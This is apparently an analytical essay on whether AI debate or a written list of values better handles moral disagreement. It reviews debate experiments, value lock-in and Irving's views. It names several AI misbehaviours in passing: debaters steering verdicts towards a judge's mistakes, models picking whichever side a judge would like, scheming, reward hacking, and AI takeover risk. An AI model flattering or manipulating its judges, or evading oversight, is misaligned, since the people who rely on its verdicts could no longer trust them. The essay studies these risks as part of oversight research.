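Debate is more vulnerable to small errors in the judge than a written list of values is to small errors in its weights. A weight that is 10% too high stays 10% too high, whereas debaters can steer one debate after another towards the judge's few mistakes. A capable system may also look for actions that score well only because of an error in the list, but the people who wrote the list can inspect it for errors without having to inspect anyone's mind.

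Errors that nearly everyone shares are harder for either method to handle. Gabriel says a good process for choosing principles should be able to deal with widespread moral error. In a town where almost everyone sincerely believes in racial segregation, a list of values written by the townspeople would probably include it. In a debate held there, the side opposing segregation could win by changing the judge's mind, so it has a reason to make the best case it can. But if the judge isn't persuaded, the system will learn to defend segregation.

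*Justice After Identity* treats human preferences as evidence about what AI should do, not as the final standard. It calls for a procedure that can evaluate preferences and distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. The segregated town shows why this is difficult, because the townspeople would draw the distinction in the wrong place.

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online forum post, argues that humans can't safely serve as overseers or alignment targets for powerful AI, even with more time to think. If that is right, longer debates and more patient judges won't solve the problem. But it gives little reason to prefer written values, since humans would have to write them.

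Neither method tolerates error better in general. I would choose debate if the main danger were designers forgetting something, and a written list if it were a clever system manipulating the judge. As debaters become very capable, the danger of manipulation may grow faster than the danger of forgetting.

### Which is easier to correct later?

A system that keeps consulting people can adapt as their moral views change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explores this idea by using voting rules to combine moral views that differ between people and shift over history. In a demonstration, a language model wrote ten answers, ranging from traditional to progressive, to each of several questions. The researchers described the outlook behind each answer with scores from −2 to 2 on six moral foundations, including care and equality.

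They deliberately made some of the answers near-duplicates, which can split a vote. Suppose 60% of people want strict limits on police cameras and 40% want no limits. If the ballot has two almost identical answers in favour of strict limits, their supporters might split 30–30, and the answer with no limits would win a simple vote with 40%. A procedure can consult people regularly and still give a lot of power to whoever writes the options. The six scores could also limit revision, because if people began to care about something that none of them measured, researchers would have trouble representing the change.

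Debate doesn't automatically keep up with people's views either. A system trained on verdicts from 2026 will keep giving answers that suited that year's judges until developers collect new verdicts and retrain it. Users who hold live debates before human judges would get more current answers, but they would lose the human time that a trained system saves. A city with a written list could also review it every year, so the advantage comes from continuing to ask people, which either method allows.

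Once people find an error in written values, they can correct it more easily than the same error in a debate system. If the city finds that one of its rules ignores people in the neighbouring town, it can rewrite the rule, retrain the system and show residents the new wording. In a debate system, the error might be spread over 50,000 verdicts, with no single verdict in which the judges decided to ignore the neighbours.

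Specifying a procedure works better than specifying values when people think the current values are wrong but can't say exactly how. Residents who find the old panel out of touch could ask the city to draw a new one by lot, without anyone having to write down what the new judges should believe. This matters a lot if today's moral views contain errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Someone must also be able to demand the change. Ely's concern about people in power blocking political change also applies to a company that selects judges, because it could keep choosing judges whose verdicts suit its business. Publishing sample verdicts and giving outsiders a say in choosing judges would make that harder. People with opposing values have reason to support such rules, since any of them could be on the losing side next time. This is a better argument for procedures than anything in the surveys, because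 it still holds when people know they have lost.

Changing the judges is a clumsy way to correct a particular value. If a city found that its AI system gave too little weight to privacy, it could strengthen one line in a written list of values. If it used debate instead, it would have to decide how much judges should care about privacy and then recruit judges who care that much.

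## Can a debate procedure be tested on moral questions?

Anyone choosing between debate and a written list of values would like to know which gives better answers. Researchers can test debate on factual questions whose answers they already know by counting how often the judge is right. Moral questions have no answer key, and designers want debate mainly for questions that lack one.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list the requirements for a good test question. The experimenters must know the answer, and a wrong answer must seem plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither debater should be able to prove its whole case at once. The judge also needs something to check, since nobody could usefully judge a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

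Few of the conditions on this list hold for the city's choice between P, which helps 100 well-off people a little, and Q, which helps ten badly-off people more. Either answer is plausible, but the experimenters don't know which is right. The debaters have no facts that the judge lacks. The judge can check the arithmetic but can't look up how much the badly-off should count.

Irving and Askell suggest two partial solutions to this. Researchers can change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, or they can use an answer from experts.

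### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Researchers could test a debate procedure for discrimination by holding two debates about the same résumé, changing only the applicant's name, and comparing the verdicts. Irving and Askell hope debate would reduce discrimination here, because an argument based on the name "might come across as obviously racist" and put some judges off.

When the two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong. If they differ for 10 out of 100 résumés, at least 10 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. Researchers can learn this without knowing any of the right answers. But the test doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, since a judge who rejected every applicant would pass it perfectly.

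Verdicts can also differ by chance, so researchers need to repeat some debates with the name unchanged. Suppose the verdict changes in 8% of those repeats and in 12% of the pairs with different names. The extra four points suggest that the name matters, while the 8% shows that judging is inconsistent even when the name stays the same. Judges would also know they were being studied, unlike the employers in the original résumé experiment, so they might try harder than usual to be fair.

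Someone also has to decide what shouldn't matter. Suppose researchers change Eve's school from an expensive private one to a struggling state one, but don't change her exam results. Alice, who thinks employers should reward achievement, would say the verdict should stay the same, while Bob, who thinks they should take disadvantage into account, would say it should change. Even ignoring the applicant's name is somewhat controversial. Some supporters of affirmative action want employers to favour groups they used to turn away, and the name may be the only sign of an applicant's group. A test that requires the same verdict whatever the name would count their view as a mistake.

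### Borrowing an answer from experts

In the other test, two experts agree on an answer, and one argues against it before a layperson. Irving and Askell call the shared answer "only approximate truth" but good enough for an informative experiment. They mention ethics as a possible subject, along with science and law.

Irving and Askell informally tried debates at OpenAI in which laypeople judged questions from theoretical computer science. In an early attempt, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. They then let the judge ask questions throughout. In the next debate, two experts who held the same view argued about how fast a quantum computer could solve a well-known logic problem, with one of them lying. Nobody has proved the answer, so what counted as correct depended partly on expert judgment. All the judges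 identified the liar. Irving and Askell offer the debate as an illustration, not as data.

In an ethical version of the test, debaters might argue over whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Suppose the ethicists the researchers consult all say no, but one agrees to defend the killing. Philosophers might be good at this, since Irving and Askell list philosophy, law and politics as the fields whose experts may have practice in building misleading but consistent cases. But most judges would already know what they think about the surgeon, so the honest side could win even if the debate didn't help them decide.

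A harder test needs a question on which ethicists agree but the public disagrees with them. Suppose all ethicists thought that well-off people must give a third of their income to charity, and most of the public thought there was no such duty. The experimenters would mark a judge as wrong for leaving the debate unpersuaded, which assumes that ethicists know better than the public. In physics, successful predictions support such an assumption. Ethicists can say that they have thought about the question for longer and removed more inconsistencies, which is some reason to trust them. A sceptic could reply that people with unusual values are more likely to study ethics.

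The dishonest expert's job is also different in ethics. The liar had to say false things to defend a wrong answer about quantum computers, and the honest expert could look for contradictions in them. But the ethicist defending the surgeon can truthfully say that five people will live instead of one. If the judges reject her case, they may not have caught a lie. They may have come to share the experts' view, or held it from the start.

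### What did the first experiments on factual questions find?

Most debate experiments have used questions with known answers, and many of the early ones asked about stories. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate made human judges more accurate when they couldn't read the story but could question the debaters for as long as they liked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human and AI judges both did better as the debaters became stronger.

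*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) then tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. When the researchers assigned the adviser its answer at random, debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but on the other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

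This matters for moral questions because no text is being withheld from the judge of P and Q. If debate works mainly by giving the judge information, its best results come from the situation least like a moral dispute between people who agree on the facts.

### Can debate help people with strong opinions?

People often have strong opinions about moral questions, but seldom about the plot of a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closer to moral questions in this respect by using 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They chose 68 judges from 650 people. Half the judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim as true or false, spent about 11 minutes with either two AI debaters or one AI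 consultant, and then answered again. There were 448 usable sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Consultancy did the most damage when a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of those judges ended with the right answer. Having an opposing debater seems to have protected judges from this. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The lead for sceptics may be due to chance, since Rahman and colleagues give p = 0.2 in their text, although one of their chart captions gives p < 0.01.

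Debate moved both groups towards the truth, which is encouraging, but it's less clear that it brought them closer together. A sceptic can be right about a particular claim, and the two groups started with almost the same accuracy and gained the same amount. If their mistakes were unrelated, a sceptic and a mainstream judge would have agreed on about 53% of claims before the debates and 58% afterwards. Researchers can see a clear improvement in accuracy because they have an answer key. On a moral question, where they have none, they would see only a slight rise in agreement and couldn't tell whether people were agreeing on the right answers.

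The debaters also had scientific sources to cite. Rahman and colleagues had AI models classify the debaters' tactics. The most common tactic by far was presenting conflicting evidence, which the models found for about two-thirds of the claims. Appeals to empathy and personal stories were rare. Alice and Bob can't argue about P and Q by presenting conflicting evidence, because they already accept the same evidence.

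### Can debate correct people who start out wrong?

Carro and colleagues made the judges' task harder in their 2026 study. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the technology being debated. For instance, some judges thought supersonic aircraft had never existed. They might then read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported research.

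The study collected 507 human judgments across several formats. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Consultancy made no significant difference. The best results came from combining several judges' votes after the debate and giving confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them, so some of the answers scored as correct could be wrong.

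Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to another subtopic. Some participants read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one. After the debate on 1970s policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These participants scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. The score was close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debates, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But their estimate of the difference ranges from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no transfer to good transfer.

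Even good transfer here would show only that correcting a belief about supersonic aircraft affects other beliefs about supersonic aircraft. It wouldn't show that someone who judges debates about aircraft well would also judge debates about ethics well. Irving and Askell say researchers need evidence that judging skill carries over in this way before anyone can trust debate on questions without a separate source of truth.

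AI judges gained much less than people. Among judges without any instructed belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most worryingly, debate pushed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief the researchers had instructed them to hold about the topic. Copies with a true belief improved slightly, from 91% to 93%, while copies with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%.

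If a model of the judge did this on moral questions, debate would strengthen the model's initial values, whatever they were, and no answer key would reveal the problem. However, some other models with false beliefs did improve, and Rahman and colleagues' AI judges, when given the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants, reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, better than the participants themselves. Carro and colleagues also suspect that their instructions confused the models by asking them both to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons.

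### When does debate beat simpler methods?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate as a way to produce training rewards. One AI model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it right or wrong. They tried this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge.

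Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairings, compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked what they said. For example, if a critic named an input that makes a program fail, a good judge would work through that input. The judges in the unsuccessful pairings tended to note that the critic disagreed without checking the criticism. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

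These conditions are hard to apply to moral questions. Testing whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong moral answers is circular, like the search for superjudges. The judge can check a critic's objection up to a point, by confirming that a principle has the consequence the critic objects to, but must still decide whether that consequence is unacceptable. Elasky and colleagues say it is only a hypothesis that their results carry over to subjects where no program can verify the answer.

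In the exam-question study by Jiang and colleagues, judges scored 62.1% after cooperative discussion and 49.2% after debate. The debate score was also slightly below the 50% a judge would have scored by tossing a coin between the two models' answers, and below the 57.0% scored by judges who read the models' separate arguments, with no exchange between them.

Cooperation has its own weaknesses. The more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who knew which model to trust could have done slightly better by skipping the discussion. With stronger judges, debate beat cooperation by about three points, reversing the ranking. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models reason in good faith, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate partly for models that might not.

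In some of the cooperative discussions, both models settled on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues could count these cases because they knew the correct answers. If two models discussed police cameras and agreed, researchers couldn't tell whether one had persuaded the other with a good argument or both had picked up the same bias in training.

### What happens in debates about moral dilemmas?

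In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates mostly on moral dilemmas. They began with 250 scenarios from research on moral and causal judgment and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models for their position on each question, then asked again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model changed its position, which left 145 of the 300.

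Rewording a dilemma without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer, so this is another invariance test. At least one of the four models failed it on more than half the questions. Each model may be more consistent than that suggests, because if the models' failures were independent, each would need to fail on only about 17% of the questions to produce this result.

The models then debated the remaining questions in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that the researchers told to be objective. In some debates both sides wrote their statements at the same time, and in others they took turns, so one side could answer what the other had just said. When they took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second, so it failed an invariance test too.

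The models were also more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. Carro and colleagues treat arguing against one's own belief as a kind of lying, and conclude that their 2025 results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That definition is sensible, but it weakens the link between honesty and right answers, which debate depends on. A debater who sincerely held a terrible moral view would count as honest, so honest debaters could win every time and all the verdicts could still be wrong.

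The judge may also have agreed with the debaters beforehand. AI models learn from similar data and often have similar opinions, so a debater could seem persuasive just by saying what the judge already thought. Carro and colleagues recognise that the judge's beliefs might have affected the results, and they had a different model compare pairs of arguments. That model gave higher marks to arguments that debaters had made against their own beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. Training on debate verdicts and training on ratings of argument quality might therefore push a system in opposite directions.

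Another result suggests that debaters might flatter a judge's values. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own and let the model choose a side. For example, they told one model that put duty above retribution to expect a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. Models tended to choose the side the judge would like. A debater who does this on a factual question risks having an opponent expose a false claim, but there may be no such risk on a moral question.

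*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, another study from 2025, had three AI models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models debated in pairs and all together, in every possible speaking order, so that the researchers could see how the format affected who got the blame. Researchers could use the forum users' verdicts as an answer key, but this would treat the majority opinion on Reddit as moral truth.

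Neither these two studies nor the factual experiments measure whether debate leads people to better moral verdicts. Carro and colleagues say they can't compute the judge's accuracy on their questions.

### Would success on facts carry over to ethics?

The best reason to expect some transfer to moral questions is that judging an argument is partly a general skill. Irving and Askell also suggest that comparisons between methods may transfer better than exact scores. Debate might keep its advantage over another method on moral questions, even if nobody knows how accurate it would be there.

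However, the results of these comparisons vary even among factual settings. Debate beat consultancy for people judging COVID-19 claims, but not for Claude Sonnet 4 judging claims about technology. It helped with only three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings. Cooperation did better than debate with weak judges but worse with stronger ones. To predict how debate would compare on a moral question, researchers would need to know which of these settings the question most resembles.

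Whether a debate procedure can be tested on a moral question probably depends on why people disagree about it. If Maya opposes police cameras because she doesn't know how many assaults they prevent, the debate is like one about a story she hasn't read, where the evidence that debate helps is fairly good. If she knows the facts but has made a mistake in reasoning, she is more like a judge checking a computer program, where debate sometimes helps. But if she knows the facts, reasons well and simply cares more about privacy than Alice does, her case is unlike any of the factual experiments, because they all used questions with a right answer that better information or reasoning could have revealed.

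Some theoretical work makes this limit explicit. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who checks randomly chosen details of an AI's claim. If a conference schedule has 50 requirements and breaks one of them, each random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem, so enough checks that find no problem justify accepting the schedule. The paper excludes statements that have no definite truth value, because a check would have nothing to find.

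The factual results may also be too favourable. Most of the recent experiments used models not trained to win these debates. Irving and Askell want to know how judges cope with the best possible debaters, since a judge who catches an unpractised liar may still be fooled by a practised one. Carro and colleagues say that their 2026 results describe average performance, not the worst case that a determined debater could find. On moral questions, a trained debater could look for the judge's prejudices as well as gaps in the judge's knowledge.

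Researchers could still test whether debate helps people apply the values they already have. They could ask 200 people how many assaults a year police cameras would have to prevent to justify the loss of privacy. The same people would then judge debates about cameras in a city where the researchers know how many assaults the cameras prevent and the judges don't. If the cameras prevent 50, someone who said 30 should favour them and someone who said 80 should oppose them. If 60% of verdicts matched the person's own standard before the debate and 80% did afterwards, the researchers could conclude that debate had helped, without having to know which standard was right.

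This test assumes that the number people gave at the start represents what they really value. But a good moral argument might rightly persuade someone that 30 was too low. Researchers could ask for the number again afterwards, but if it had risen to 60, they would have to decide whether the person had learned something or a debater had manipulated them. They could get some evidence by varying the speaking order. If people's numbers rise when Bob speaks last and fall when Alice does, the change probably has little to do with the quality of the arguments.

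## Can the remaining value judgments be postponed or left to debate itself?

If researchers can't tell whether a debate has improved someone's values or only changed them, designers have a reason to postpone moral disagreements and use debate only where people largely agree. They can't postpone some choices, such as which rules a debate should follow, but perhaps debaters could argue about those too. Designers could then admit that their procedure depends on value judgments while making very few of those judgments themselves.

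### Is it safe to wait?

Irving defended waiting in his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He wanted debaters to be able to win by admitting that nobody knows the answer yet, and acknowledged that this assumes "it is safe to be slow about certain ethical or directional decisions". The driver of a car with no brakes has to swerve left or right around an obstacle without stopping to think. Irving hoped that a civilisation's choices are different, and that people would deal with urgent dangers now, including threats to human survival, and take their time over the rest. He believed this, but called it "a very strong assumption about the world".

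In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell also use the example of failed brakes, and argue that over the long term, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. People facing a possibly catastrophic decision can delay it and gather more data. Doing nothing may not be the best option, but it leaves the world roughly as it would have been without a powerful AI system.

The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a wrong choice would do 1,000 units of irreversible harm, and another year of thought would cut the chance of choosing wrongly from 30% to 20%. Waiting would prevent 100 units of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself does less harm than that. For decisions about humanity's long-term future, a permanent mistake could be bad enough to justify even a long delay.

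Most decisions aren't like this. Suppose the city that can afford either P or Q has to spend the money this year or lose it. If its AI system answers "we do not know yet", nobody gets anything. Both judges, the one who adds up benefits and the one who counts benefits to the badly-off double, value each programme at 60 units or more and waiting at 0, so both would put waiting last. Irving and Askell's other fallback, an action that is reasonable whoever is right, works better here because either programme is better than none. But the city still has to pick one, and the people who would have gained from the other will lose out.

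In the camera dispute, waiting gives one side what it wants. If the city has no cameras, Omar gets his way and up to 50 preventable assaults a year still happen. If the city has already installed them, they keep running despite Omar's objections. A system that recommends inaction whenever people disagree therefore favours the status quo.

### Who decides which questions can wait?

Designers who want to postpone contested questions need a way to recognise them. Irving and Askell suggest that social science could help. They cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that people's political views differ because they weigh the same fundamental moral considerations differently. Similar research might predict which disagreements would survive long reflection. It could distinguish a dispute about how much privacy matters, which may never end, from one about how many assaults cameras prevent, which better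 evidence could settle.

Such research wouldn't tell designers how much disagreement should be enough to postpone a question. If they postpone every question on which 10% of people dissent, a small minority can block almost any change. If they postpone only when 40% dissent, the system will overrule some very large minorities. People who benefit from the current arrangement would also have a reason to prolong disputes. To keep its cameras in place, a company that already runs them for the city would only need enough people to go on disagreeing about whether to remove them.

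Widespread agreement can also reflect a shared error. In the town where almost everyone believes in racial segregation, few people dispute the question, so the system would answer it immediately. A rule that postpones questions only when people disagree allows no extra time to correct errors that nearly everyone shares.

### Will everyone else wait?

When Irving said it was safe to be slow, his interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that this holds only if people coordinate and have no incentive to go ahead with whatever they think best, and Irving agreed. A company whose system outputs "we do not know yet" when asked whom to hire could lose customers to a competitor whose system recommends a candidate. Employers would then be acting on the competitor's view of fairness while the more careful company's customers were still deliberating.

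In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development was now, or some time in the past. He was talking about the technology and not about ethical decisions, but its pace affects how long people have to deliberate about them. He thought one developer would find it hard to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, might be enough. Even then, he expected progress to continue, but more slowly. His most likely date for superintelligence was two to three years away.

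Irving also said that the training methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies in a pure race would find it hard to use the ones that work. Debates that end in "we do not know yet" have a similar disadvantage. If he is roughly right about the timing, people who postpone a moral question today may have only a few years before very capable AI systems start acting on some answer to it.

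### What does avoiding lock-in require?

The most important part of postponement is preventing anyone from making today's values permanent. This seems to require very little of designers, who don't have to say which values are right, only that people should be able to change them later. Irving hoped that if some form of reflection couldn't be trusted on a question, debate would produce the answer that the question was too dangerous to decide.

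But wanting to keep questions open is itself a value, which assumes that present values could be wrong and that future people's judgment deserves some weight. Many people hold both beliefs and still want some questions settled for good. They might want a permanent ban on slavery, for example. Designers who make an exception for slavery have started a list of values, and they will have to decide what else belongs on it.

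Preventing lock-in can also require action. If a government tried to use AI to stay in power forever, other people would have to stop it, so they would need to agree on what counts as lock-in. A dictatorship that nobody can remove clearly counts. A constitution that takes a two-thirds vote to amend is a harder case, because it protects some values from a majority that wants to change them.

### Could debate be limited to alignment research?

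Designers could use the delay to have debaters work on alignment itself, so that debate would only have to work until a better method replaced it. Irving suggested asking them, "What is an even better way to build AI alignment?" The debates might run to a hundred steps, and people would question the resulting method until they trusted it enough to switch. Another possibility was to ask for a perfect theorem prover, a proof-checking program with no bugs that a superintelligent system could exploit, and then to demand a proof that an alignment method works.

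UK AISI sketched a more detailed plan of this kind in 2025. In it, the AI agent in the offline data centre works on developers' research questions for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then hold several debates on questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" and use the paper only if it passes all of them.

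Resolution, whose founders include members of UK AISI's alignment team, is investing heavily in automating alignment research, including its work on debate. When it announced its grant later in 2026, it repeated its argument that "the time to automate alignment is now". It isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals).

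How much moral judgment this work needs depends on the question. Checking a proof for errors needs none. Whether a training method reduces reward hacking is mostly a factual question once researchers have agreed what counts as reward hacking. But deciding which alignment method is "better" can require a value judgment. Suppose one method makes a system follow its user's instructions more reliably than another does, but also makes it more likely to harm other people. Two researchers could accept every test result and still disagree about which method is better, because one cares more about users' freedom and the other about protecting third parties.

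A perfect theorem prover wouldn't settle this. Before it could prove that an alignment method works, someone would have to define "works" mathematically. The prover can establish that a system meets the definition, but not that people should want such a system. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also says that its research on how neural networks learn might reveal the "knobs" that control a model's behaviour but not where to set them, because that depends on how the model should behave. It expresses the hope that scalable oversight will help with the settings. If that oversight takes the form of debate, the settings will depend on the judge's values.

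Even UK AISI's plan, which excludes questions involving value judgments, implicitly relies on some. It allows a certain number of wrong answers as long as they can't add up to an "unacceptable" outcome, and people have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable. The plan also has a second copy of the system help developers prioritise research directions, and a developer who worries most about AI systems seizing power would set different priorities from one who worries most about discrimination.

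But much of the judgment in research isn't moral. Resolution says researchers need taste to choose which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and this taste is mainly a sense of what will turn out to be true or fruitful. Two people with opposite views on abortion could have equally good taste in experiments. Restricting debate to alignment research therefore removes a large share of the moral disagreement, probably more than any change to the rules could. If the research succeeds, developers will be able to make AI systems meet a specification more reliably, but people will still have to agree on the specification.

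### Could debate choose its own rules?

Perry asked Irving whether debate could also decide which questions a system should answer, by predicting whether people would want them answered. Irving said it could, although developers would still have to decide whether people should vote before or after they reflect. Designers could also ask debaters how long a debate should last, whether to allow emotional appeals, and who should judge. If one debater proposed a rule that gave it an unfair advantage, the other would have a reason to expose it.

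Irving gave 80,000 Hours two examples of how this might work, both from Robert Caro's biographies of American politicians. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson watched who was in the chamber and called votes when his side had more people there. Robert Moses wrote bills for New York's state government with clauses that gave him power, and nobody noticed them until the bills had passed. Irving thinks that an equally skilled opponent could have pointed out both tricks, and that people would have fixed the rule Johnson was exploiting.

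This is plausible for unfair tricks, since almost everyone agrees that a law shouldn't depend on which senators happen to be out of the room. It works less well when people disagree about what is fair. Suppose the city asks the judge who adds up benefits to decide a debate about who should judge P and Q. Handing the decision to the other judge would mean choosing Q, which produces 40 fewer units. For the judge who counts benefits to the badly-off double, handing it over would mean losing 20 weighted units. Both have equally good reasons to keep the decision, and each could sincerely conclude that they are the right person to make it.

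The same thing can happen with voting rules. Suppose that on a panel of five voters, three prefer to decide everything by simple majority and two prefer a two-thirds rule, which would require four votes.

| Rule the panel starts with | Proposed replacement | Votes for the replacement | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Two-thirds | 2 | 3 | Simple majority stays |
| Two-thirds | Simple majority | 3 | 4 | Two-thirds stays |

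The voters and their preferences are the same in both rows, so the outcome depends entirely on which rule the panel started with. The panel keeps either rule when it uses that rule to decide, so the result doesn't show which rule the panel ought to use.

A stricter test would require a rule to win enough votes to be adopted under its own terms. Simple majority passes with three votes out of five, while the two-thirds rule fails because it gets only two of the four votes it needs. But someone has to choose the stricter test. People often favour two-thirds rules because they think established arrangements should stay until opposition to them is very broad. They would say an existing rule only needs to survive a challenge, so choosing between the tests involves much the same disagreement as choosing between the rules.

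Applying a procedure to itself can still expose some bad choices. If four of the five voters preferred simple majority, they could abolish the two-thirds rule by a two-thirds vote. If three preferred the two-thirds rule, they could replace simple majority with it by a simple majority vote. With five voters, both rules survive this test only when exactly three people prefer simple majority. With 100 voters, both survive whenever between 50 and 66 people prefer it. The test therefore eliminates one of the rules when opinion is lopsided enough, but not over a range of closer divisions, where the choice of rule is most likely to be controversial.

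Some terrible rules pass easily. For example, "The first voter decides everything" survives as long as the first voter likes it, whatever the other four think.

Replacing the vote with a debate doesn't remove the problem, because a debate about rules needs rules of its own. Suppose a debate limited to six statements concludes that six statements are enough. Someone who thinks a good debate needs twenty will object that the debate ended before anyone could explain why more were needed. The designers could hold a longer debate about the limit, but they would have to choose that debate's length too.

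### Doesn't every inquiry have to start somewhere?

A defender of debate can answer that no method of inquiry has an independent justification for its first rules. Scientists use the instruments they have to build better ones, and legislatures use their existing rules to amend those rules. Nobody can set aside every belief at once, so people start with the judgments they have and improve them when they notice what goes wrong. On this view, it's unfair to reject debate for lacking an independent justification, since the first version of a written list of values would lack one too.

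This is a good answer to anyone who demands a procedure free of prior commitments. But whether a method improves from within depends on where it starts. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that majority voting can turn slightly good judgment into very good judgment, and slightly bad judgment into worse. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other, the majority is right with probability

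3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Suppose developers train new judges to be exactly as accurate as that majority, let three of them vote, and repeat the process. If accuracy starts at 60%, it rises to 65% after one round and 97% after five. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 3% after five rounds. In practice, judges trained on the same verdicts would share many of their mistakes, so voting would correct fewer mistakes than these figures suggest.

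The arithmetic is the same if 60% is just the share of judges who favour P over Q. After five rounds, support for P would have risen from 60% to 97%. The voting itself would have produced this agreement, and would have done the same for Q if 60% had favoured Q at the start, but people watching might think the judges were converging on the truth. A procedure that improved itself in this way could lock in a modest majority's values without anyone deciding to.

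Irving told 80,000 Hours about a similar dependence on the starting point. He hopes that good behaviour has a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which further training makes an AI system better. A system that starts outside it might become much worse. He said the character training that AI companies already do aims to guide stronger models towards whatever idea of goodness their developers have written down. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, based on a talk Irving gave in October 2025, contrasts a world where alignment is a search for good basins with one where it is a security problem against an adversary, and says nobody knows which world we are in.

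Improving from within also requires some way to notice mistakes that the procedure misses. According to Irving, DeepMind once trained its Go program against itself until its rating looked superhuman, and then a human player beat it easily. The developers found the flaw because they tested the program against someone outside its training. In moral debates, the people who lose could play a similar role, as Omar does when he objects to the cameras. But his objection can correct the procedure only if the designers have to listen to him, and they can't always tell a mistake in the procedure from a disagreement about privacy. One side of the dilemma about idealising holds that no moral truth exists apart from what people conclude on reflection. If that is right, "improvement" may only mean a change that the current judges approve of.

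People also have to survive their mistakes. Irving pointed out that developers who accidentally train a weak model will eventually notice and fix it, but they don't get another attempt if a model takes over the world. He used a 20% failure rate as an illustration. If each new generation of models carried that risk of takeover, the chance of getting through five generations safely would be about one in three.

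Defenders of debate who rely on improvement from within therefore don't need a complete moral theory, but they must believe that today's judges can usually recognise a change for the better and that people will be able to reverse changes that turn out badly. The segregated town could also start from its own judgments and revise them whenever its judges agreed, and it might still stay segregated for a very long time.
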